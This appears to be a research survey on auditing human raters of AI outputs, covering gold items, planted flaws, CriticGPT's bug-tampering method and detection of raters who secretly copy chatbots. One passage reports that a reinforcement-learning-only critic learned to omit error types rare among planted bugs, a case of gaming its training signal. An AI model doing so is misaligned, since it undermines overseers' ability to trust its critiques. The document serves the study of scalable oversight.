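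*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends a smaller set of a few tens to a hundred gold items. Fewer are needed because the items are chosen to be clear-cut, so each carries more information. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer in a pair to the other. Human experts then screen the pairs with probabilities furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets, the model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most certain.

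One study tested gold items on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Some raters got ordinary task items with known answers, and others got items containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who answered all the gold items correctly were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger for the ordinary task items than for the instructions. The result suggests that gold items should look like ordinary work. It doesn't show that they detect copying, and in later experiments on AI suggestions, check questions did not detect the suggestions' influence.

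Repeating items avoids the need for an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving each rater some items twice, much as Swedish researchers had asked census coders to code the same material again. If a rater labels a share $\eta$ of the items carefully, and the second label on those items is a random guess with probability $\delta$, the two labels match with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta(1-\delta)$. With $\delta$ at 10%, a rater who is careful on every item matches 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of them matches 86% of the time. In their calculations, this method needs fewer items than expert checks over a wide range of conditions, especially when most preferences are close to 50-50.

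But the model assumes that careless raters guess. A rater who copies the same suggestion both times would pass with a perfect score.

Pay complicates the calculation further. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyzed a contract that pays a bonus to raters whose gold score passes a test. With more gold items, a careful rater becomes almost certain to pass, so raters can reduce their effort until their quality is just above the passing mark. As gold items are added, the pass decision therefore becomes reliable much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict. In a similar model, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the company's loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of monitored items when pay has two levels, and to the number itself when pay rises steadily with the score. Both results come from models of idealized raters who weigh effort against money, not from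 measurements of labeling operations.

### Raters who recognize gold items

The binomial calculation fails if raters treat gold items differently from the rest. Checco and colleagues showed how a group of raters could identify the gold items without anybody leaking the answers. Suppose 60 raters each label 50 of 1,000 ordinary answers and 10 of 50 gold items. If the items are distributed evenly, each ordinary answer gets three labels and each gold item gets twelve. Raters who compared the items they had seen could pick out the gold items because they come up more often.

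In the system that Checco and colleagues built, a browser plug-in removes identifying details from the page and turns each item into a short numerical fingerprint. A server collects these fingerprints, groups similar ones and counts how often each group occurs. It then fits a statistical model that separates frequent items from rare ones, and the plug-in shows each rater the probability that the current item is gold. Similar texts have similar fingerprints, so generating many variants of a gold item doesn't necessarily hide it.

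In the experiments, raters who used the system spent more time on the flagged items but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. However, if raters take more care over gold items than ordinary ones, their gold scores overstate the accuracy of their ordinary work. A rater who copies the assistant's answers could also use the warnings to read only the flagged items and copy the rest. Building the gold set from items the assistant got wrong would not prevent this, because the rater would check the assistant's answers on exactly those items.

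Rotating gold items makes them harder to recognize but requires more of them. In the example with 60 raters, the operation could retire each gold item after three uses, so that it appeared no more often than an ordinary answer. The operation would then need 200 gold items instead of 50.

### Easy items and wrong reference labels

Requiring gold items to have unambiguous answers favors easy items. All raters then score higher on gold than on real work, and the copier may gain the most. If a gold set contained only items on which the assistant is right, the copier would score 100%, the checking rater 97.5% and the unaided rater 83%. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose gold items by a reward model's certainty, which could also favor the copier if the assistant tends to be right on those items.

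Harder gold items are more informative, but their reference labels are more likely to be wrong. Two audits in 2026 found high error rates in tests that experts had written or reviewed. These tests measure AI models, not raters, but like gold items, they compare an answer with a reference that the organizers trust.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) put the share of problems with ambiguous wording, wrong answers or faulty checking programs at 7% at the original release. By October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about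 a third of the problems.

The corrected version followed on June 12, 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI math capabilities, presumably in part because the old one had marked some correct answers wrong. The experts' vetting had not been enough to establish how many errors remained.

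SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, with automated tests that check whether a solution is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they flagged. OpenAI reported material faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected working solutions.

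OpenAI audited only problems that its model often failed, so 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole set. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the 362 unaudited problems may include more faulty ones. OpenAI recommended switching to another test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that test's tasks are broken too.

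Ordinary gold items are usually much easier than these problems, so their error rates are probably lower. But even a low rate matters when an auditor builds a set from the assistant's errors. The auditor finds those items by looking for disagreement between the assistant and the reference label, and sometimes the reference label is the wrong one.

If 5% of the reference labels in the running example are wrong, independently of the assistant's mistakes, the assistant disagrees with the reference on 15.8% of the items. The assistant is wrong on 11.4% and the reference on 4.4%, so more than a quarter of the supposed assistant errors are correct verdicts. On 50 of these items, a perfect rater would score only about 36, and the checking rater would score about 18 instead of 25. An auditor should have these items judged again before using them to score anyone, and should also recheck gold items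 that several otherwise accurate raters get wrong in the same way.

### Scores that raters cannot see

Raters could help find wrong reference labels, but they often don't know how an operation scores their work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. It lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way these workers lack control over their work. Of the respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks without adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. The respondents may not be typical of all raters, but their answers suggest that some low gold scores come from poor training or lack of time.

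Some raters want stricter checks. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a contractor on the platform Outlier who was surprised by the amount of low-quality work and complained about people who tried to cheat, then protested when they lost access. Checco and colleagues, by contrast, argue that operations should base quality control on trust rather than observation.

Keeping gold items secret keeps raters from recognizing them, but it also means raters can't challenge the reference labels, because they don't know which items they were scored on. An operation could disclose gold items after retiring them and let raters dispute the labels before it excludes anyone based on their score.

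## Planted flaws and model-written critiques, 2022 to 2024

A gold item's reference label can be wrong because it depends on an expert's judgment of whether the item is flawed. An auditor who plants a flaw in an item doesn't need that judgment. The auditor also knows where the flaw is, and so can distinguish a rater who found it from one who marked the item as flawed for another reason.

### Error seeding in software

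Software testers were planting errors decades before anyone did so to evaluate AI. Someone adds known errors to a program, and testers who don't know where they are search for errors of every kind. The share of planted errors they find then serves as an estimate of the share of real errors they find. If there are $S$ planted errors and the testers find $s$ of them, along with $r$ real errors, the estimated total number of real errors is

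$$\hat N = r\,\frac{S}{s}$$

Suppose the testers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 60 real ones. The estimated total of real errors is 60 × 20/15 = 80, which leaves 20 still to find. The 95% interval for a detection rate of 15 in 20 runs from 53% to 89%, so the total could be from about 68 to 113.

The formula also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the testers find only half of the real errors, there are 120 in total, and 60 remain instead of 20. Planting more errors would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix this.

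Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* describes a version of this method that needs no planted bugs. If a company's own testers find 20 bugs, outsiders find 20, and four are the same, the outsiders found 20% of the bugs the company knew about. If their 20 bugs are also 20% of the total, there are 100 bugs. This assumes that unknown bugs are not fundamentally different from known ones. If both groups mostly find the easy bugs, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. For the same reason, two raters who share blind spots look more accurate than they are.

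Raters also flag things that aren't flaws. The unaided rater in the running example flags 270 answers, of which only 150 are flawed. An auditor who knew that this rater catches 75% of flaws, and who counted all 270 flags as real, would estimate 360 flawed answers when there are 200. Let $h$ be the share of flawed answers that the rater flags, $f$ the share of sound answers, and $q$ the share of all answers. The share of answers that are really flawed is then

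$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{h-f} = \frac{0.27-0.15}{0.75-0.15} = 0.20$$

Planted flaws supply $h$, but the auditor needs sound items to measure $f$.

### Threat images in airport screening

Airports plant flaws in live work. Real bombs and guns are so rare in cabin baggage that a screener's ordinary record says almost nothing about whether he or she would notice one. In *threat image projection*, software adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and tells the screener the result. The share of projected threats that a screener reports is the hit rate. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

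The average hit rate at the airport in the study was 88%. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images for realism and judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some of these showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse.

Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still defend using it to compare screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test. That is evidence that one test predicts the other, but nobody can check either against real attacks, which almost never happen.

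A hit rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a screener could score 100% by sending every bag for a manual search. Researchers often combine the two rates into one measure of ability:

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The unaided rater, who flags 75% of flawed answers and 15% of sound ones, has a $d'$ of about 1.7, as does a rater who flags 90% of flawed answers and 33% of sound ones. By this measure, the second rater is more willing to call an answer flawed but no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

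Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this measure on 31 professional screeners. When they told the screeners to flag bags more readily, $d'$ fell, although the screeners' ability had presumably not changed. A different measure stayed constant:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(h) - s\,z(f)\bigr]$$

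$s$ is the ratio of the spread of the screener's evidence on harmless bags to its spread on bags with a threat. Sterchi and colleagues recommend setting it to 0.5 and reporting the result alongside $d'$. With that setting, the two raters no longer tie, and the unaided rater scores 1.5 while the other scores 1.9. The right value of $s$ may differ for people who review chatbot answers, so an auditor who hasn't measured it should report both rates instead of a single score.

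### Why people miss rare flaws

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarizes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one. They missed 16% when a tenth of the images did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Professionals show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during ordinary work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*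 cites the study for a miss rate as high as 30%.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews research on why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Searchers look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that no target is present, and become less willing to report one. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate both fall. An audit that plants flaws in half of the items therefore overstates how vigilant raters are when flaws are rare.

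An assistant can make flaws rare among the answers it leaves unflagged, where catching them matters most. In the running example, 67% of flagged answers are flawed, compared with 40 of the 760 unflagged answers (5.3%). If the effect carries over from images to text, even a rater who means to check every answer will tend to miss the flaws that the assistant missed.

It's less clear that planting targets makes people better at finding them. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, according to *Individual differences*. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people screen each case. Checkers in the 1959 coding study improved once they knew about the planted errors, so knowing they were being tested may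 matter more than the extra targets.

### Deliberately misleading summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced planted flaws to the study of AI-assisted rating. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained a model to critique short summaries that answered a question about a longer text. One rater wrote an honest summary and then a misleading one with a hard-to-detect flaw. Other raters wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted.

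Unassisted raters found something to criticize in 54% of the summaries the model itself had written and gave an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while raters assisted by model-written critiques found something to criticize in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. These figures alone don't show that assistance improved the ratings because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, the raters may have been accepting misleading critiques of good summaries.

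The planted flaws helped distinguish between the two possibilities. The person who wrote each misleading summary also wrote a critique of its intended flaw, then checked whether other raters had found that flaw and whether their other critiques were valid. Assisted raters found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted raters. The summary writers judged about the same share of critiques valid, 71% with assistance and 73% without.

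Assisted raters wrote more critiques than unassisted raters, so they also produced more invalid ones. Based on the averages that Saunders and colleagues report, assisted raters wrote about 0.96 valid and 0.39 invalid critiques per misleading summary, compared with about 0.62 and 0.23 for unassisted raters. Assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The check covered only misleading summaries, so it didn't measure how often raters accept a false criticism of a sound summary.

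### How OpenAI planted bugs in code

The CriticGPT study by McAleese and colleagues (2024) used planted flaws on a larger scale, in computer code that ChatGPT had written for real users. CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques. The study called the planting procedure *tampering*:

1. A contractor edited an answer to introduce a subtle bug. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists. The contractor changed it so that it created several references to a single list, and editing one would change them all.
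2. The contractor described the bug as though he or she had caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor ran an AI critic on the altered code three times. If the critic found the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one.
4. The contractor compared several critiques of the altered code and scored each from one to seven on whether it identified the planted bug.

The third step is a weak filter for any single bug but a useful one across many. If a critic has probability $c$ of catching a bug on each of three independent attempts, it misses the bug at least once with probability $1-c^3$. A bug therefore passes the filter 14% of the time if the critic catches it on 95% of attempts, 49% of the time if it catches it on 80%, and 88% of the time if it catches it on half. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably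 subtler for both the research team and the critics.

The recorded description gives the fourth step a definite answer, because the contractor only has to decide whether the critique mentions that particular bug. Without the description, a critique can be hard to grade, since the contractor may struggle to verify obscure claims or may overlook the same problem the critique left out. Contractors also scored whether the critique missed any other serious problems.

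Contractors tended to overrate critiques based on their own bug descriptions when comparing them with model critiques. For the final evaluation, OpenAI therefore hid the source of each critique and made sure that nobody rated a critique they had written. A more experienced reviewer also checked the ratings on a random sample of each contractor's tasks, with a median of 14% checked per contractor.

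Planted bugs would be useless if the editing left obvious traces. To check for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, which suggests that there was no trivial giveaway. Larger models did better, but the test can't show whether they detected the bugs themselves or traces of the editing.

### What the critics and contractors caught

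CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

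Raters preferred model critiques to human critiques more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted. For naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's at the same rate.

Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. Contractors working alone reported the fewest of both. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the assisted contractors' critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60% of the time.

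This pattern fits the way the contractors edited pre-filled critiques. They deleted comments more often than they added them, which removes false claims but leaves out bugs the critic missed. The study doesn't show how many of those bugs the contractors would have found by reading the code without a critique.

OpenAI's summary of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that contractors sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing model-written critiques that reported nonexistent bugs, but it doesn't say how often.

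An operation can change how many of these errors raters face. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one that maximized

$$\text{predicted quality} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A higher $\lambda$ selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The study did not establish which setting leads to the best labels. An auditor has to know the setting, because a rater who trusts critiques completely will make different mistakes at different settings.

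### Agreement with a known bug

Raters agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also agreed more on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. They often disagreed when comparing critiques of ordinary low-rated code without such a description.

Some of this improvement comes from asking raters an easier question. Checking a critique against a written description takes less judgment than deciding whether code is sound, so high agreement on the first task doesn't show that the same raters would agree on the second. But the descriptions also improved the training data. Critics that OpenAI trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect the raters' lower agreement was the cause.

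### Two results without planted bugs

The same study ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of the "flawless" answers by a similar amount.

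This is good evidence that a critic can help an operation choose which labels to recheck, but weaker evidence that the critic was right in all of those cases. The critic had selected the answers in the 24% group, so they may well have contained more flaws. The raters also knew which flaws the critic had reported, which may have led some of them to see flaws that weren't there. Neither group contained answers that OpenAI knew to be sound, so the comparison can't separate these effects.

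McAleese and colleagues ran another experiment on difficult competition problems, for which they had reference labels. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version that did not use the search for better critiques, and it missed many of the bugs. The result still matters for audits, because operations want more accurate labels, and catching more planted bugs measures that only indirectly.

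### Later code reviewers

These figures describe models from 2024. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer reviewer can inspect a whole code repository and run programs. In the paper's tests, these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

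The newer reviewer also makes a different trade-off. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some real problems so that it would raise fewer false ones, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, since programmers can ignore correct comments or act on wrong ones. It also leaves out bugs the reviewer didn't comment on. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. When an assistant is more precise, the raters who use it see fewer false allegations, so missed flaws become the main error for auditors to watch for.

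### Are planted flaws like real ones?

McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the natural bugs raters had found in ChatGPT's code. A contractor's score on planted bugs may therefore understate their performance on ordinary code, whereas airport screeners' scores on projected threats probably overstate their performance. How hard a planted flaw is to catch depends on who plants it and what instructions they follow.

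But the natural bugs are a biased sample too, because a rater had already caught every one of them. Suppose half of all real flaws are easy and raters catch 90% of them, while the other half are hard and raters catch 30%. Raters then catch 60% of all flaws. A second rater would catch 75% of the flaws that a first rater caught, because three quarters of those are easy, but only 37.5% of the flaws that the first rater missed. An auditor who tested raters on previously detected flaws would overestimate their performance, especially on flaws that no one has caught yet.

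The comparison therefore shows that planted bugs are harder than the natural bugs people find, but not whether they are harder than natural bugs in general. The test set that Trębacz and colleagues used has the same limitation, because it contains only issues that people had identified.

Planted flaws can also differ in type from natural ones. Relative to ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT that relied on reinforcement learning alone did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Raters whose pay depends on catching planted flaws could learn to do the same. An operation can reduce this risk by having many different people plant the flaws and comparing the types they choose with those that turn up in ordinary work.

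The objection is most serious when an auditor uses planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain, as in the software formula. It matters less when an auditor compares two raters on the same items, unless one of them is unusually good at finding the kind of flaw people tend to plant.

### Four kinds of item for assisted raters

Saunders and colleagues planted flaws but did not test false criticisms of answers they knew to be sound. The CriticGPT study measured both missed and invented bugs in critiques, but not how often contractors accepted each kind of error. An audit of assisted raters can fill these gaps by pairing both sound answers and answers with planted flaws with right and wrong critiques. This design is a synthesis of the research, and none of these studies used it.

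| Answer | Critique | Failure that the item reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Points out the flaw | The rater dismisses a correct critique |
| Planted flaw | Misses the flaw | The rater relies on the critique to find flaws |
| Sound | Alleges a false flaw | The rater accepts an allegation without checking it |
| Sound | Alleges nothing | The rater sees flaws that aren't there |

The second and third failures are both undercorrection, but a rater who is very good at avoiding one can be very bad at avoiding the other. A fourth hypothetical rater, the allegation checker, verifies everything the critique alleges and looks for nothing else. The next table shows the share of verdicts each rater would get right, assuming that planted flaws are as hard as real ones and that the checking rater corrects both kinds of assistant error equally often.

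| Rater | Flaw pointed out | Flaw missed | False allegation | Sound, no allegation | Accuracy on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Unaided rater | 75% | 75% | 85% | 85% | 83.0% |
| Checking rater | 97.5% | 50% | 50% | 97.5% | 91.8% |
| Allegation checker | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |

The allegation checker has the highest accuracy but never finds a flaw that the assistant missed. A gold set drawn at random from the assistant's errors wouldn't expose this. Two thirds of those errors are false allegations, so the allegation checker would get about 33 of 50 right, compared with 25 for the checking rater. The allegation checker might suit an operation that mainly wants clean labels, but not one that employs people to find what its AI systems overlook.

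The auditor can create flawed items by tampering with answers. The auditor runs the assistant on an altered answer several times, keeps one critique that catches the flaw and one that misses it, and randomly assigns each rater to see one of the two. Because all the raters judge the same flaw, a difference between the two groups must come from the critique or from chance. To produce false allegations, the auditor can instruct the assistant to criticize an answer that experts have found sound. Saunders and colleagues made their model critique even perfect summaries, so the auditor doesn't need to write the allegations by hand.

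The sound answers should also contain harmless edits, so that raters can't recognize the flawed ones by traces of editing. Raters should have to describe the flaw they found. If a critique misses the planted flaw but alleges a false one, a rater who believes it will correctly mark the answer as flawed, but the description will show that the rater didn't find the real problem. A rater may also find a real flaw in an answer the auditor thought was sound, so someone has to review the description before counting the rater's verdict as a mistake.

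The auditor can estimate accuracy on ordinary work by reweighting the four scores, as with a gold set built from the assistant's errors. In the running example, the weights are 16%, 4%, 8% and 72%. These weights can't come from the planted items, because the auditor chose their proportions. Measuring how often the assistant misses real flaws requires blind relabeling of a random sample.

If the planted flaws are too easy to find, the accuracy estimate is slightly too high, but the estimate of remaining flaws is much too low. Suppose the checking rater finds half of the planted flaws that the assistant missed, but only a quarter of the real ones. True accuracy is then 90.8% rather than the estimated 91.8%, and the assistant and the rater both miss 30 real flaws in every 1,000 answers rather than the estimated 20.

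The audit shouldn't make unflagged flaws much more common than usual. Adding 50 items of each kind to 1,000 ordinary answers would raise the flawed share of answers without an allegation from 5.3% to 10.5%. Adding the same 200 items to 10,000 ordinary answers would raise it only to 5.8%. The operation then has to remove the altered answers and the false critiques from its data, or a model trained on them could learn the planted mistakes.

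## Finding raters who copy an assistant, from 2023

An auditor can show raters a wrong critique of a planted flaw only if the operation supplies the AI assistant. Since 2023, researchers and labeling companies have looked for hidden chatbot use by checking the text raters write, records of their on-screen activity, and how closely their labels match those of AI models.

### Chatbot use in a summarization task

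In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarize abstracts of medical papers in about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people but easy for ChatGPT. They received 46 different summaries.

To identify the AI-written summaries, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. In tests, the classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at least a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% probability. The 95% intervals are wide (31% to 61% and 20% to 45%) because there were so few summaries.

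A script also recorded each worker's keystrokes and pasting. Workers pasted text into 41 of the summaries, but pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, because many of them pasted phrases from the abstract. Thirteen of the 41 summaries had less than 10% overlap with the abstract, so their pasted text must have come from somewhere else. The classifier, at its stricter setting, marked ten of these thirteen as AI-written, so the keystroke records support its results.

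### Later estimates

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific and estimated LLM use at 33% to 35%, based on 168 summaries (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different combinations of requests and obstacles. Estimated use was 27.6% among workers who had neither. It fell to about 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and also either disabled pasting or displayed the abstract as an image. Asking workers to summarize "in your own words" made no clear difference.

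These measures had drawbacks. Among the summaries that the classifier labeled as human-written, those by workers who had received the direct request contained fewer of the abstract's key words. Disabling pasting also removes one of the best signs of chatbot use.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in 2025 and looked for AI-written answers to the open-ended questions. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had no proof of which answers were AI-written, so these figures depend on how they interpreted pasting, keystrokes and the answers. On Prolific, they asked one group of 50 to avoid AI and flagged nobody in it, but they flagged so few people in the comparison group that the difference may be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered data quality.

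Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of these submissions, or 1.00%, with no detectable increase over time. They used an AI model to classify which conversations counted, and its agreement with human annotators on a sample of 100 submissions had a kappa of 0.76.

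Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of about 217 each. The true rate of AI use could be higher, since three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because many people there use ChatGPT less often.

An estimate of 1% across all kinds of study is compatible with an estimate of 33% on a task that ChatGPT does easily. An AI company can't infer from either figure how many of its own contractors use chatbots, because those contractors may do the same kind of work for weeks, under different rules and for different pay.

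According to Sehgal and colleagues, researchers on Prolific rarely penalized AI use. They approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the worker's chat included study instructions that prohibited AI.

### Dismissals and screenshots in 2026

Contractors who train AI models can lose their jobs for the same behavior. In September 2026, Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had been dismissed for using AI. One called it the surest way to be removed quickly. Another contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

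Cox also obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. The instructions prohibit reviewers from using GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, or similar tools, and describe such tools as unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They also must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

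Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in tools and systems to detect misuse, and immediately removes experts once it confirms they used AI to complete a task. Mercor didn't explain in its statement what counts as confirmation. The tools might not be text detectors, because software can also monitor a contractor's screen.

One company's software took screenshots at random times, according to HuffPost Greece, which summarized a New Scientist report from June 2026. A worker called Bob, who had broken the rules by using AI himself, was later promoted to a job that involved catching others. He said some screenshots showed ChatGPT minimized or open in another tab, and the names of folders on people's desktops also gave them away. Another worker, Alice, said only the most careless got caught, because anyone could tell a chatbot to avoid its usual habits.

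If a chatbot is visible on a rater's screen for 5% of the working day, twenty random screenshots have a 64% chance of showing it at least once, and fifty have a 92% chance. Screenshots won't show it if the rater photographs the item with a phone and reads the answer there. A visible chatbot also doesn't prove copying. Carol, a third worker in the same account, first used AI to check her own work against the guidelines, although she later ran everything through it.

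*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording mouse movements, window switches and keystrokes, and comparing the number of keystrokes with the length of the final answer. A long answer with few keystrokes is strong evidence of pasting. Switching windows is weaker evidence, because Xu and Malkin found that online participants often browse other websites during surveys, and raters who check facts have to leave the page. Fast work alone is also a poor sign, since time spent was barely related to accuracy in later experiments.

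### False accusations

When AI use is rare, even a good detector's flags are mostly wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 answers are AI-written, it flags 90 AI-written answers and 198 human ones, so 69% of its flags are wrong. If 33% are AI-written, it flags 2,970 AI-written answers and 134 human ones, so only 4% of its flags are wrong.

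Published error rates for detectors come mostly from small tests or from text that researchers generated themselves. In 2023, GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT, and they cite a detection rate of 26% for OpenAI's own detector. Their custom classifier did much better, but they had trained it on output from the same simple prompts, so it may miss text from a worker who tells the chatbot to write differently.

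There was even less evidence on false alarms in real use. The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, but a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would have a 5% chance of flagging none out of five. A worker could also have retyped a chatbot's answer, so the five summaries may not all have been human-written. In the larger Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues found that their classifier and GPTZero disagreed on about one summary in seven.

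Asking workers whether they used AI is not conclusive. In that experiment, 31 workers had finished impossibly fast or pasted text with blank lines characteristic of ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted using AI, even though the researchers had promised to pay them anyway. Another 31 workers admitted it although neither these checks nor the classifier had flagged them.

Looking at many answers by the same rater should help. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, an honest rater who writes 100 answers would get two flags on average, while one who used AI for half of them would get 46. But false alarms may not be random. If an honest rater naturally writes like a chatbot, the detector may flag them repeatedly. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, since a fast worker who likes dashes shows two of the signs on every task. An auditor could reduce this problem by comparing the suspicious answers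 with text the rater wrote under supervision.

It's not clear that human reviewers do better than detection software. Xu and Malkin cite a study in which people were only slightly better than chance at recognizing AI-written text. A reviewer who sees a contractor's whole record has more evidence, but Cox reports no error rate for such reviews. Keeping the reasons secret also makes it hard for an honest contractor to contest an accusation.

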